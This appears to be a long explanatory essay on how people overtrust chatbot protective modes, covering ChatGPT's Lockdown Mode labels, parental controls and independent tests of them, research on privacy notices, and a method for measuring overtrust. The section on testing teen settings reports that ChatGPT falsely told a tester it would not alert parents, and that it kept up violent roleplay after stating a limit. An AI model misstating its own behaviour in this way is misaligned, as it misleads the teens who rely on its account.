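Research on news headlines suggests that people take a missing warning as a sign that a headline has passed a fact-check. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 12 true and 12 false headlines to 5,271 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Some participants saw no warnings, while the others saw half the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the group that saw no warnings gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. In the group that saw warnings, the average was lower for tagged false headlines, at 0.187, but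 higher for untagged ones, at 0.229. The increase was statistically significant but tiny, less than a third the size of the decrease.

A second experiment used a much more visible red "FALSE" stamp. Its 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group also saw "TRUE" stamped on some of the true headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
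|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines stamped "FALSE" | (none) | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When participants saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. When some headlines were also stamped as true, the figure fell to 16.0%, and participants were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than those who saw no stamps.

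The inference is reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader should trust an unmarked headline somewhat more if fact-checkers might have examined it. But the inference misleads people because fact-checkers can't check most false headlines.

OpenAI, by contrast, built the features it labels and has presumably assessed them. A user who thinks an unlabeled feature is less risky than a labeled one may well be right, but would be wrong to conclude that it has no risk. The labels mostly cover features that connect to a network, so file uploads presumably don't get one. Yet OpenAI gives uploaded files as an example of how a malicious instruction can get into a chat, even in Lockdown Mode.

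The effect is probably not the same size for ChatGPT's labels. Participants judged 24 or 32 headlines in a row and could compare marked with unmarked ones, while a ChatGPT user may see one label in a settings menu and not think about it again. Participants in the second experiment were also told that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. The group that saw only "FALSE" stamps was told that headlines found to be true would have no stamp. OpenAI's users get no such explanation, which could make the inference weaker. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing not to share a headline, whereas ChatGPT users may ignore a label they understand because they want a useful feature.

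The effect could be strongest when OpenAI removes a label. Someone who avoided a feature because of the warning would have good reason to conclude that the feature is now safe, although OpenAI's rule requires only that the risk be reasonably mitigated.

Putting a "Standard risk" badge on every other feature would be a poor solution, even though marking the items that passed solved the problem for headlines. The badge would invite the kind of misreading that led Chrome to replace its padlock with warnings about the exceptions. OpenAI could instead add a sentence beside each label explaining that unlabeled features can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Nobody appears to have tested whether users would read it.

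## Parental controls and teen settings in chatbots

Parents rely on parental controls, but their children face the risks that remain. These controls are meant to prevent harmful conversations, or at least alert an adult to them, whereas Lockdown Mode is meant to stop private data from leaving a chat. Parents who misjudge the protection may not find out, because they don't see the conversations.

### What ChatGPT's controls do

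OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and announced age prediction in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). In August 2026, it grouped its protections for 13- to 17-year-olds under the name ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features inside ordinary ChatGPT rather than a separate app. These features reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting.

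Parents can add more controls by linking their account to their teen's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent gets a notice if the teen does.

Linking a parent's account to a teen's changes less by itself than the parent might expect. It turns on safety alerts and lets the parent manage certain settings. Voice mode, image generation, memory and the use of the teen's chats for training stay on until the parent turns them off. Quiet Hours, which blocks ChatGPT at set times, has no effect until the parent schedules it.

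OpenAI may alert a linked parent when trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or when it permanently closes the teen's account over violence. It is also gradually introducing alerts about conversations it ends and accounts it suspends over violence. Alerts briefly describe the type of concern, but the parent never sees the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript.

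OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of its parental controls. Its help page says that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. The launch post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), calls the guardrails "not foolproof" and says that the company will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, which it considers better than staying silent.

### What remains when the controls work

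| Situation | What remains |
|---|---|
| No parent has linked an account | The teen version still applies, but nobody receives alerts |
| The teen uses ChatGPT without logging in, or another chatbot | The parent's settings and alerts don't carry over |
| ChatGPT takes a teen for an adult | The teen loses the full teen protections |
| The system misses signs of distress | The parent hears nothing |
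| The system raises a false alarm | The parent may confront the teen over a harmless chat, and the teen may unlink or stop confiding |

ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they use it and how long their account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* calls the estimate "not perfect". An adult mistaken for a teen can correct the error by giving an outside company a selfie or an identity document.

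The opposite mistake is harder for a parent to fix. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teen as 18 or older, it removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. It notifies the parent, but OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that only the teen can verify their age, so the parent has to persuade the teen to do it and accept more restrictions.

It is also hard for parents to know what getting no alert means. It could mean that nothing is wrong, that the system missed something, or that the teen is talking to a different chatbot. People tend to read a missing warning as a good sign, as they did with untagged headlines, and parents have strong reasons to hope that nothing is wrong.

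### Whether the alerts arrive

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published the most detailed independent test, *ChatGPT for Teens*, in October 2026. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it.

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, starting in the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

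OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The Youth AI Safety Institute checked and found it had linked some accounts for less time than that and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but didn't give the number in each group, so the result is weaker than it looks. OpenAI mentioned the delay in a help article only after the test. Until then, a parent who had just linked the accounts had little reason to think the alerts weren't working yet.

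Four alerts did arrive during the longer tests:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the linked account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

The two alerts for 541 prompts are not a detection rate, because one alert can cover many messages and a reply should probably mention a helpline well before OpenAI contacts someone's parents. It is more worrying that the alerts didn't include when the conversation took place and that no more arrived as the testers continued.

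The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single message is. This is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while those in the shorter test were free, and some of the free accounts may not have finished linking. A better test would give new and old accounts the same conversation, on the same plan, a day after linking.

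A missing alert isn't always a failure. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have endangered a real teenager in her position. OpenAI has to set one threshold for alerting all parents, though some would help and others would make things worse.

Teens can also misunderstand the alerts. The help page described them accurately, but ChatGPT wrongly told one tester, who was using an account with alerts turned on, that it wouldn't contact parents. A teenager who believed this might disclose something they wanted to keep from their family.

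### Filters, crisis replies and age

The filters worked better than the alerts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual and romantic roleplay and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians judged that much of what it wrote in crisis conversations was sound. ChatGPT was less reliable with violent roleplay, where it sometimes stated a limit and then continued the scene. It also kept talking like a friend, despite OpenAI's rules against encouraging emotional dependence.

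The testers also compared replies to 201 prompts for which the psychiatrists thought a crisis resource was warranted:

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

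The institute's headline finding that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" referrals comes from the third row. But almost all the replies after the launch told the teen to talk to an adult, so few left the teen without a suggestion of someone to talk to. The drop in hotline referrals is still a concern, especially for prompts about suicide and self-harm, where the rate fell from 88% to 77%. The teen settings may not have caused the drop, since OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't warrant one.

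OpenAI told Axios that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). That is consistent with the test, because the total can rise when more teenagers discuss a crisis, even if each conversation is less likely to produce a hotline number.

To test age prediction, the testers posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but never moved an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so seven days was too short to show that the system fails. In the meantime, users get some added protections, but weaker ones than in the teen version.

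OpenAI's wording could mislead parents about when teen protections are on. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users will be placed under these protections automatically if the system estimates that they are under 18 "or they state their age is between 13 and 17". A parent could reasonably think that telling the chatbot the user's age is enough, and take a reply that mentions the age as confirmation that the protections are on. The account settings are a better guide because they show whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18.

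The institute and OpenAI also disagree about what counts as a failure. Parents can schedule Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. Testers could leave this mode and get finished homework. The institute counted this as a flaw, while OpenAI said it had designed the feature to be flexible. The help page says that Study Hours don't restrict access to ChatGPT, but a parent who sees only the name and a timetable could easily expect them to.

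According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence, and its rating of "Unacceptable Risk" shows little sign of favoritism.

### Meta, Google and specialized apps

ChatGPT's large competitors have similar weaknesses. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts and protections where available, and concluded that all four were unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. It credited the companies with work on suicide prevention but found systematic failures in how the chatbots handled conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The test did not cover what the companies told parents.

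TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its teen safeguards on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

Faster alerts seem technically possible. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But those apps are built for such conversations, while ChatGPT has to detect them among homework questions and fiction from over a billion weekly users, so alerting parents as quickly could cause many more false alarms.

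### What parents know about chatbot use

In the fall of 2025, Pew surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the teens said they used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teen did.

Most of this gap seems to come from parents' uncertainty. About three in ten parents weren't sure whether their teen used chatbots, and only 18% said their teen didn't, half the share of teens who didn't report using them. Parents who are unsure might welcome a tool that tells them more. About four in ten parents had never talked to their teen about chatbots. Similarly, in a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than four in ten said no parent had discussed AI safety with them.

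Only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, and 12% of teens said they had done so, according to Pew Research Center (2026). An alert would matter most in these conversations.

The Pew survey doesn't measure what parents think of ChatGPT's parental controls. It began four days before OpenAI launched them, and its questions covered chatbot use, not safety settings.

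### Do parents overestimate the controls?

The evidence that some controls fail is much stronger than the evidence that parents overestimate them. The institute warned that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents "false confidence", but it tested accounts and didn't survey parents. No published study appears to have asked parents with linked accounts what they think triggers an alert, how soon they expect to receive it, or whether they think they can read the chats.

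Research on older parental controls, such as those on phones and tablets, shows mainly that many families don't use them. The Family Online Safety Institute surveyed 1,000 American children and 1,000 of their parents in early 2025 (FOSI's *Connected and Protected*). About half of the parents used controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 43% on laptops (MadeForMums' *Fewer than half of parents use parental controls on their kids’ devices*), and 54% of the parents felt their children were safe online (Greenfield (2025)). Some of that 54% may have trusted the controls too much, but others may not have used any.

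ChatGPT's controls probably have the same adoption problem. In an October 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media pointed out that the controls help only if parents know about them, take the time to link accounts and get their teen's permission. Better alerts would make no difference for families who never link accounts.

Parents also don't seem to trust technology companies much. In a 2026 FOSI survey, only 27% of parents thought these companies were effective at protecting their children from harmful content, compared with 41% of children. But a parent can distrust a company and still trust one of its features too much, for example by assuming that OpenAI's alert about self-harm will arrive.

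Imperfect controls can still reduce harm. A filter that blocks sexual roleplay protects a teen even if the alerts are unreliable, and alerts that arrive only some of the time are better than none if the parent stays as attentive as before. But a parent who stops asking questions because they expect ChatGPT to alert them may know less than one who never linked the accounts. Experiments have tested whether reassurance leads people to take more risks, but not with parents and chatbots.

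In the available surveys, parental controls don't seem to have replaced supervision across families as a whole. FOSI found that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every type of device, and nine in ten children felt they could tell their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. But these figures can't show whether parents who link their accounts supervise less afterwards.

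## Whether plain statements of limits change behavior

If users overestimate a protective mode, the obvious remedy is to tell them plainly what it leaves exposed. The table compares the explanations, warnings and other signals that researchers tested in the earlier cases. A dash marks an outcome missing from a study's main results.

| What people saw | Did they understand more? | Did they feel safer? | Did researchers measure behavior? | Did behavior change? |
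|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers' own texts about private mode | A little, with two of 12 texts | – | No | – |
| A 15-minute tutorial on private browsing | Yes, a great deal | – | No | – |
| A long text about an encrypted messenger | Yes | – | No | – |
| Short texts inside a working messenger | Not measurably | – | Only whether people opened the long text | – |
| Animations of encryption | – | No | No | – |
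| Explanations of a trusted execution environment | Yes, about the threat they named | Perhaps slightly | No, only stated willingness | – |
| Company names in Chrome's address bar | – | – | Yes | Hardly |
| A full-page warning at a bank login | – | – | Yes | 27 of 57 people stopped |
| A panel listing personal details in a chatbot message | Partly | – | Yes | Eight of nine students masked some or all of them |

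Most of these studies ended with a questionnaire. Researchers observed what people did with their data in only three cases, and none tested a scope statement. The bank's warning and the panel that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested both interrupted people, and behavior changed after each. The company name appeared in the address bar without interrupting anyone. The panel also offered to mask the details, so its effect may have come from the offer rather than the explanation.

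The ratings in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* can't show whether plain statements of limits change behavior, because participants were judging chatbots they only imagined using. Experiments outside chatbots have measured what people reveal and whether they take part, and some results were the opposite of what a designer would hope for.

### More control, more disclosure

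In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) tested what happens when people have more say over whether their information becomes public. They first invited 132 students to fill in a 40-question survey for a new campus networking site, with every question optional. One group read that the site would publish a profile built from their answers, while the other read that it would publish only a random half of the profiles.

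The second group faced half the chance of exposure but revealed less, answering 61.5% of the intrusive questions compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers attribute this to the lottery taking away the students' sense of control. The second group's answers to open questions about their courses were no shorter, which suggests they weren't just making less effort because they expected a smaller audience.

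In the second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers also varied whether faculty could see the profiles. Letting faculty see them made students in the lottery group answer fewer intrusive questions, but it had much less effect on students whose profiles were certain to be published. The exact size of this smaller effect is unclear because the paper's statistics for it contradict each other. Students worried more about privacy when publication was uncertain and only students could see the profiles than when publication was certain and faculty could see them too.

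The third experiment most closely resembles a privacy setting. Researchers asked 134 students 10 yes-or-no questions about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, for anonymous publication in a research bulletin. Some students read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for everything or one beside each question. The share of questions for which students gave an answer and allowed its publication was about 25 percentage points higher with the single box than with no box, and 36 points higher with separate boxes. Yet students without boxes could already prevent publication by skipping a question.

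Another group could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, which makes a person much easier to identify. Everyone in this group agreed to publish all three, and they were no more guarded about the sensitive questions.

Brandimarte and colleagues call this a control paradox. People control whether they release information, but the harm depends on who sees it afterwards and what they do with it. Having control over the release seems to distract people from their lack of control over what happens next. A temporary chat could have the same effect, because deciding whether the conversation enters the history may feel like deciding who can read it.

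The third experiment has another possible explanation, because it had no neutral group and "answering means we may publish" is itself a plain statement of a consequence. The boxes may have made some students more open, or that sentence may have made the others more careful. The second possibility would be evidence that scope statements can change behavior. Brandimarte and colleagues argue that students reacted to the feeling of control and not to the risk. They don't claim that anyone revealed too much, since there is no objective standard for that.

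Other cues can mislead people too. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) asked 890 visitors to the New York Times website about sensitive behavior, either directly or as an aside to a question about ethics. Of those asked directly, 12.9% admitted cheating on their taxes, compared with 21.7% of those asked indirectly. In later experiments, people admitted more on an unprofessional-looking website, although other participants rated such a site as riskier. That effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers mentioned privacy at the start. So a privacy reminder before people begin typing can apparently change what they reveal, at least by cancelling a misleading cue.

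### Descriptions of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise to data so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever stolen from work. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has stolen then says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says "yes" 25% of the time. No single answer proves that a person has stolen, but with enough answers the researchers can estimate how many people have.

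The formal definition limits how much one person's data can affect the result. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one entry, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In the coin example, δ is 0 and the ratio of the two probabilities is at most 3, so ε is about 1.1.

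In the local version, people's own devices add noise before sending anything, so the organization never has the true data. In the central version, the organization collects the true data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker or a court could obtain the real records.

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and research papers. Most did not indicate which version of differential privacy was in use. The researchers condensed them into six short descriptions and surveyed 1,208 American workers on Mechanical Turk, some of whom saw no description. Participants imagined sharing their salary with a transparency initiative or their medical records with a research charity.

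One description claimed that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". The table gives odds ratios for how it changed people's expectations compared with no description. The first column of figures comes from a separate survey of 1,216 people.

| Possible leak | People who wanted to know about it | Odds of expecting protection | Protected in the local version | Protected in the central version |
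|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other organizations | 60.3% | 2.27 | Yes | No |
| The organization itself | 55.3% | 1.43 (not significant) | Yes | No |
| A hack | 52.1% | 2.58 | Yes | No |
| An analyst at the organization | 43.5% | 2.46 | Yes | No |
| Published graphs | 40.8% | 2.40 | Yes | Yes |
| A court order | 39.8% | 1.86 | Yes | No |

For a typical central system, four of the five significant increases are overtrust. The reader cannot notice this, because the same sentence would be roughly right about a local system.

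None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. Cummings and colleagues suggest this is because the description people saw often didn't address the leak they cared about. That explanation fits the vaguer descriptions better than this one, which raised expectations about five of the six leaks. With only about 170 people per description, the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

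The separate survey got a clearer response by addressing people's own concerns. The researchers asked which leaks each person wanted to know about, then randomly told each person that the risk was zero, about the same as the risk of a data breach exposing their bank account in the next year, or higher than that. Among people concerned about hacks, the odds of being willing to share were nearly three times as high for those told the risk was zero as for those told it was high, and nearly twice as high for those told the middle level.

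People concerned about court orders reacted differently. Hearing that there was no risk doubled their odds of sharing, but hearing that the risk was reduced made no significant difference. This could matter for temporary chats, because a 30-day retention limit reduces what a court can obtain but doesn't eliminate the risk. If chatbot users think the same way, truthfully telling those who worry about courts that disclosure is less likely may not make them more willing to share.

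Both surveys measured only what people said they would do. Cummings and colleagues also point to earlier experiments by Xiong and colleagues in which descriptions of differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive details. Those descriptions were longer, and the researchers repeated them to anyone who misunderstood. They also excluded those who still didn't understand, whereas a vendor can't exclude its confused users.

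### Assurances that make people wary

Reassuring people about privacy can make them less willing to take part in a survey. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) reports an experiment in which 198 randomly chosen voters in the German town of Viernheim received letters inviting them to take part in a survey. Half of the letters included a detailed promise of confidentiality and a data protection leaflet. Among the people the researchers could reach, 41.9% agreed to take part without the promise and 22.2% with it.

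Of the 14 people who agreed despite the leaflet, 12 returned the questionnaire, compared with 16 of the 26 who agreed in the other group. The final response rates were 19.0% in the leaflet group and 25.8% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An experiment with 48 students helps explain the drop in agreement. Those who received the leaflet expected more personal questions and thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands. They apparently reasoned that nobody would promise so much protection for a harmless survey. A one-sentence promise of anonymity didn't raise these suspicions.

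The effect seems to depend on the topic. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a review of the experimental literature, found that stronger assurances did not improve response in general, but improved it slightly when the questions were sensitive. The exact wording may matter little for routine questions. Dillman, Singer and Clark tested two different assurances on census forms for 30,000 households and found no significant difference in how many people replied.

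Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) found in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* that formal privacy notices can also lower customers' trust and interest in buying, even when the notices emphasize real protection. Similarly, bulletproof glass in a house makes visitors wonder about the neighborhood. In an interview of the same title with Beck and Sanwal (2023), the researchers said they had seen the same pattern in a field study of real customers' behavior.

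### Four ways an accurate statement can fail

An accurate statement of limits fails if people don't read it. Few TextLight users read the messages in their chats carefully, and better wording can't help the rest. A vendor should put the statement where users have to respond to it, such as on a screen they must close before their first private chat. People will stop reading that too if it appears every time, so the vendor should show it only at first use or when something sensitive is about to leave the device.

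The order in which a chatbot gives reassurance and precautions also matters, because someone who reads only the first line of an answer misses what comes after it. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis asked five chatbots whether unpublished academic ideas could leak to other users. All five began by calling the risk very or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as moving sensitive work to a model on the user's own computer.

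Other people read the statement but misunderstand it, as when browser users took "won't save" as a promise from Google. Displaying such a statement more prominently would only lead more people to misunderstand it, so the wording needs to change. It should specify who can do what, as in "OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days", and the vendor should test how readers interpret it before publishing it.

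People who understand a limit but don't apply it to a new situation are harder to help. Many readers of the TEE explanations didn't conclude that a team with access to their data could steal it, and most of the students using the chatbot pasted in details they knew they could leave out. People sometimes work out the consequence themselves, but a vendor shouldn't count on it, so the statement should spell out the consequence in the situation where it matters. For example, "If you are in a lawsuit, the other side may be able to get this chat" saves the user from inferring this from a retention period.

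People can also understand a risk and accept it because they need help. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey by Liu and colleagues of 846 Chinese adults about using chatbots for health advice. Many disclosed personal information despite strong privacy concerns, partly because chatbots are convenient and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. More text might correct that mistaken belief, but it wouldn't make chatbots less convenient. A person who can't get a doctor's appointment needs a safer way to ask the question or another source of help.

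### Better text or better defaults

One position is that specific text is enough if it covers each threat and appears when the user is choosing. The evidence on understanding supports this quite well. Browser texts that mentioned employers removed most errors about employers, and people became more willing to share data when they heard about the particular leak that worried them. Text can also accommodate differences between users. A teenager hiding a chat from a sibling and an executive facing a lawsuit need different facts, and neither needs the company to decide for them.

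But nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to read. Text also can't correct a setting that doesn't do what a reasonable reader would expect. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five chatbots in February 2026 and found that at least two let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click override the user's training opt-out for the whole conversation, so a user who understood the opt-out could still lose it by rating an answer.

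A chatbot's design can also counteract the warning next to it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that chatbots built to extract personal details got significantly more of them, and that participants' awareness of privacy risks didn't match what they disclosed. Ordinary chatbots are friendly and keep the conversation going, which may also encourage disclosure even though they aren't built to extract it.

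Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that defaults and design should protect users. He praises Google's Gemini for plainly warning people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but thinks such a warning is incomplete when the product keeps encouraging people to confide in it. The warning also risks shifting the company's responsibility onto its users, a concern that European data protection authorities have raised about ChatGPT.

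His main proposal is Sealed Mode, a separate, clearly labeled part of a chatbot for topics where exposure would do the most harm. His example is "Health & Wellbeing – Sealed Mode", with six protections on by default:

- The company doesn't train on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions.
- With the user's permission, the chatbot can remember facts such as medications and allergies, but only inside this mode. The user can see and delete them.
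- The mode shows no advertising, and nothing said there affects advertising elsewhere.
- The company deletes conversations quickly, apart from short-lived security logs.
- Staff don't read random samples. They can open a conversation only under strict criteria that leave a record.
- The company limits and logs all access, and an independent reviewer checks it periodically.

Where possible, he would back these rules with encryption or protected hardware like that in Meta's Private Processing, so that users depend less on a promise. A temporary chat is a poor fit for someone who wants advice that accounts for their other medicines, because it doesn't retain that information.

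To keep people from using Sealed Mode to hide abuse, Christakis proposes that the chatbot decline requests outside health, run automated checks for emergencies and certain kinds of abuse, and allow human review in rare cases. He leaves open whether companies, a standards body or regulators should certify the mode, but insists that someone outside the company must be able to verify it. He acknowledges that his recommendations need testing.

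Sealed Mode would still need a scope statement, because it would be another named mode with limits, and "sealed" sounds even stronger than "incognito". A health profile that lasts for months could give a court more to ask for than a chat that disappears after 30 days. The users most likely to trigger human review might include those in crisis, who may care most about privacy. People would also still have to choose the mode. Someone who asks for a recipe in an ordinary chat and drifts into talking about an eating disorder would get none of Sealed Mode's protection unless the chatbot offered to switch.

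Even so, the case for changing the design instead of warning users is stronger for risks that a company controls. Shorter retention protects people who never read about it, as well as those who understand the risk but need the answer anyway. Written warnings are better for risks that depend on the user's circumstances, because default settings can't account for whether an employer owns the user's phone or a flatmate knows the passcode.

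### The cost of candor

An honest statement of a mode's limits can also deter people from using it when it would help them. Someone who reads everything a temporary chat leaves exposed may decide that the mode is useless and go back to an ordinary chat, which protects them less.

Researchers face a similar choice with Certificates of Confidentiality, which protect the identities of people in American studies from most legal demands. In *Institutional Review Boards' Use and Understanding of Certificates of Confidentiality*, 65% of the ethics board chairs surveyed agreed that certificates are an important tool for recruiting people to sensitive studies. One chair was less sure of the net benefit, because researchers must also explain the certificates' limits, which "might confuse [or] mislead" participants.

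Sounding caring is an easier way for vendors to avoid the negative effect of privacy notices. The effect disappeared when Brough and colleagues added phrases such as "We care about protecting your privacy!", and in one experiment a notice with such a phrase did better than no notice. Brough told WPTV, in *Push for tighter cybersecurity has side effects for workers, shoppers*, that these phrases build trust although they offer no legal protection. That trust is useful to a shop with sound practices, but in a chatbot's private mode such phrases could increase overtrust, because people feel safer without learning who can read the chat.

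The dilemma is probably milder for private chats than for shops. Notices did no harm among customers who already had a reason for distrust, and confidentiality promises helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. A person who opens a private chat usually has something sensitive in mind already, so mentioning privacy is less likely to alarm them. But those experiments mostly tested promises of protection, which are more reassuring than a list of what remains exposed.

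A vendor can make a statement of limits less likely to deter users by comparing the mode with what they would otherwise use. For example, "We delete this chat within 30 days. Ordinary chats stay until you delete them" states a limit and gives a reason to use the mode anyway. The comparison also has to include the risks that stay the same, such as an employer's access to a work account, or it only promotes the mode.

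## How to measure overtrust in a named mode

A test of overtrust has to ask about the risks the mode blocks as well as the risks it leaves. Otherwise, a notice that only made users more suspicious would seem to improve their understanding. A researcher or regulator could run such a test in five steps, and the first three need only an online survey.

### Steps 1 and 2: scenarios with a known answer

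The first step is to write 10 to 20 short scenarios based on the vendor's documents, with about half covering risks the mode blocks. Each should specify who does what, and when. The examples below are based on OpenAI's help page on temporary chat and assume that Maya, an invented user, left personalization on and didn't save the chat.

| Scenario | Would temporary chat prevent this? |
|---|---|
| The next day, Maya's brother finds the conversation in the chat history on her laptop | Yes |
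| OpenAI uses the conversation to improve its models | Yes |
| ChatGPT adds a fact from the conversation to its memories | Yes |
| OpenAI still has a copy a week later | No |
| ChatGPT's reply draws on something it already remembered about Maya | No |
| Maya's employer, an eligible Enterprise customer, retrieves the conversation 10 days later | No |
| A custom version of ChatGPT sends Maya's address to a booking company, which keeps it for a year | No |

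Each scenario should specify when a court order arrives and whether a copy of the chat still exists, because the answer to a question such as "Could a court get this chat?" depends on those details. Two experts should answer the scenarios independently, and the researcher should drop any on which they disagree. For Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's help page lists enough limits to write the half of the test that covers what the mode doesn't protect.

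In the second step, participants read each scenario and answer "Would the mode prevent this?" on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes a similar test in which people rated 40 emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious). Each answer shows both the person's judgment and their confidence in it.

Researchers need the confidence rating to tell false beliefs from guesses. If half the participants say that temporary chat stops an employer from retrieving a conversation, that half may be convinced of it, or all the participants may have guessed. The 12-country survey of security beliefs suggests that guessing would be common. The results should therefore include the share of participants who were both wrong and sure.

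The wording of the questions can also distort the results. In McCall and colleagues' surveys about trusted execution environments, "false" was the right answer to all five questions about protections, such as "A member of the general public can access your data", but to only one of the five about limits. Someone who answered "false" to everything would have seemed to trust the technology almost completely. To avoid this, a researcher can ask half the participants whether the mode would prevent each event and the other half whether the event could still happen.

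### Step 3: telling wariness from understanding

The third step is to calculate two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of protected scenarios that people call protected. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unprotected scenarios that they call protected. F measures overtrust, and 1 − H measures undertrust.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, combines these rates into two scores:

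d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 0.50 is in the middle, so z(0.50) = 0, while z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.25) = −0.67.

The first score, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well people distinguish protected from unprotected scenarios. It is 0 if they can't tell the two apart. The second, c, measures general suspicion. It is negative if people lean towards thinking the mode protects them and positive if they lean towards doubt.

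Suppose a researcher tests a mode before and after the vendor adds a notice about its limits. The figures in this table are invented, and the last row shows what a better notice might achieve.

| | H | F | d′ | c | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% |
| After the notice | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 72.5% |
| After a better notice | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.96 | −0.30 | 82.5% |

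The first notice cut overtrust from 0.50 to 0.25 but raised undertrust from 0.10 to 0.30. Since d′ fell slightly, people were no better at telling which risks the mode blocks and had instead become warier of all of them. A vendor that reported only F could present this notice as a success. The better notice reduced overtrust by the same amount without increasing undertrust.

A notice that only makes people more cautious could still do more good than harm if the risks the mode doesn't protect against include losing a job and the ones it does are mostly embarrassing. The scores show what kind of change took place, but someone has to judge whether it was an improvement.

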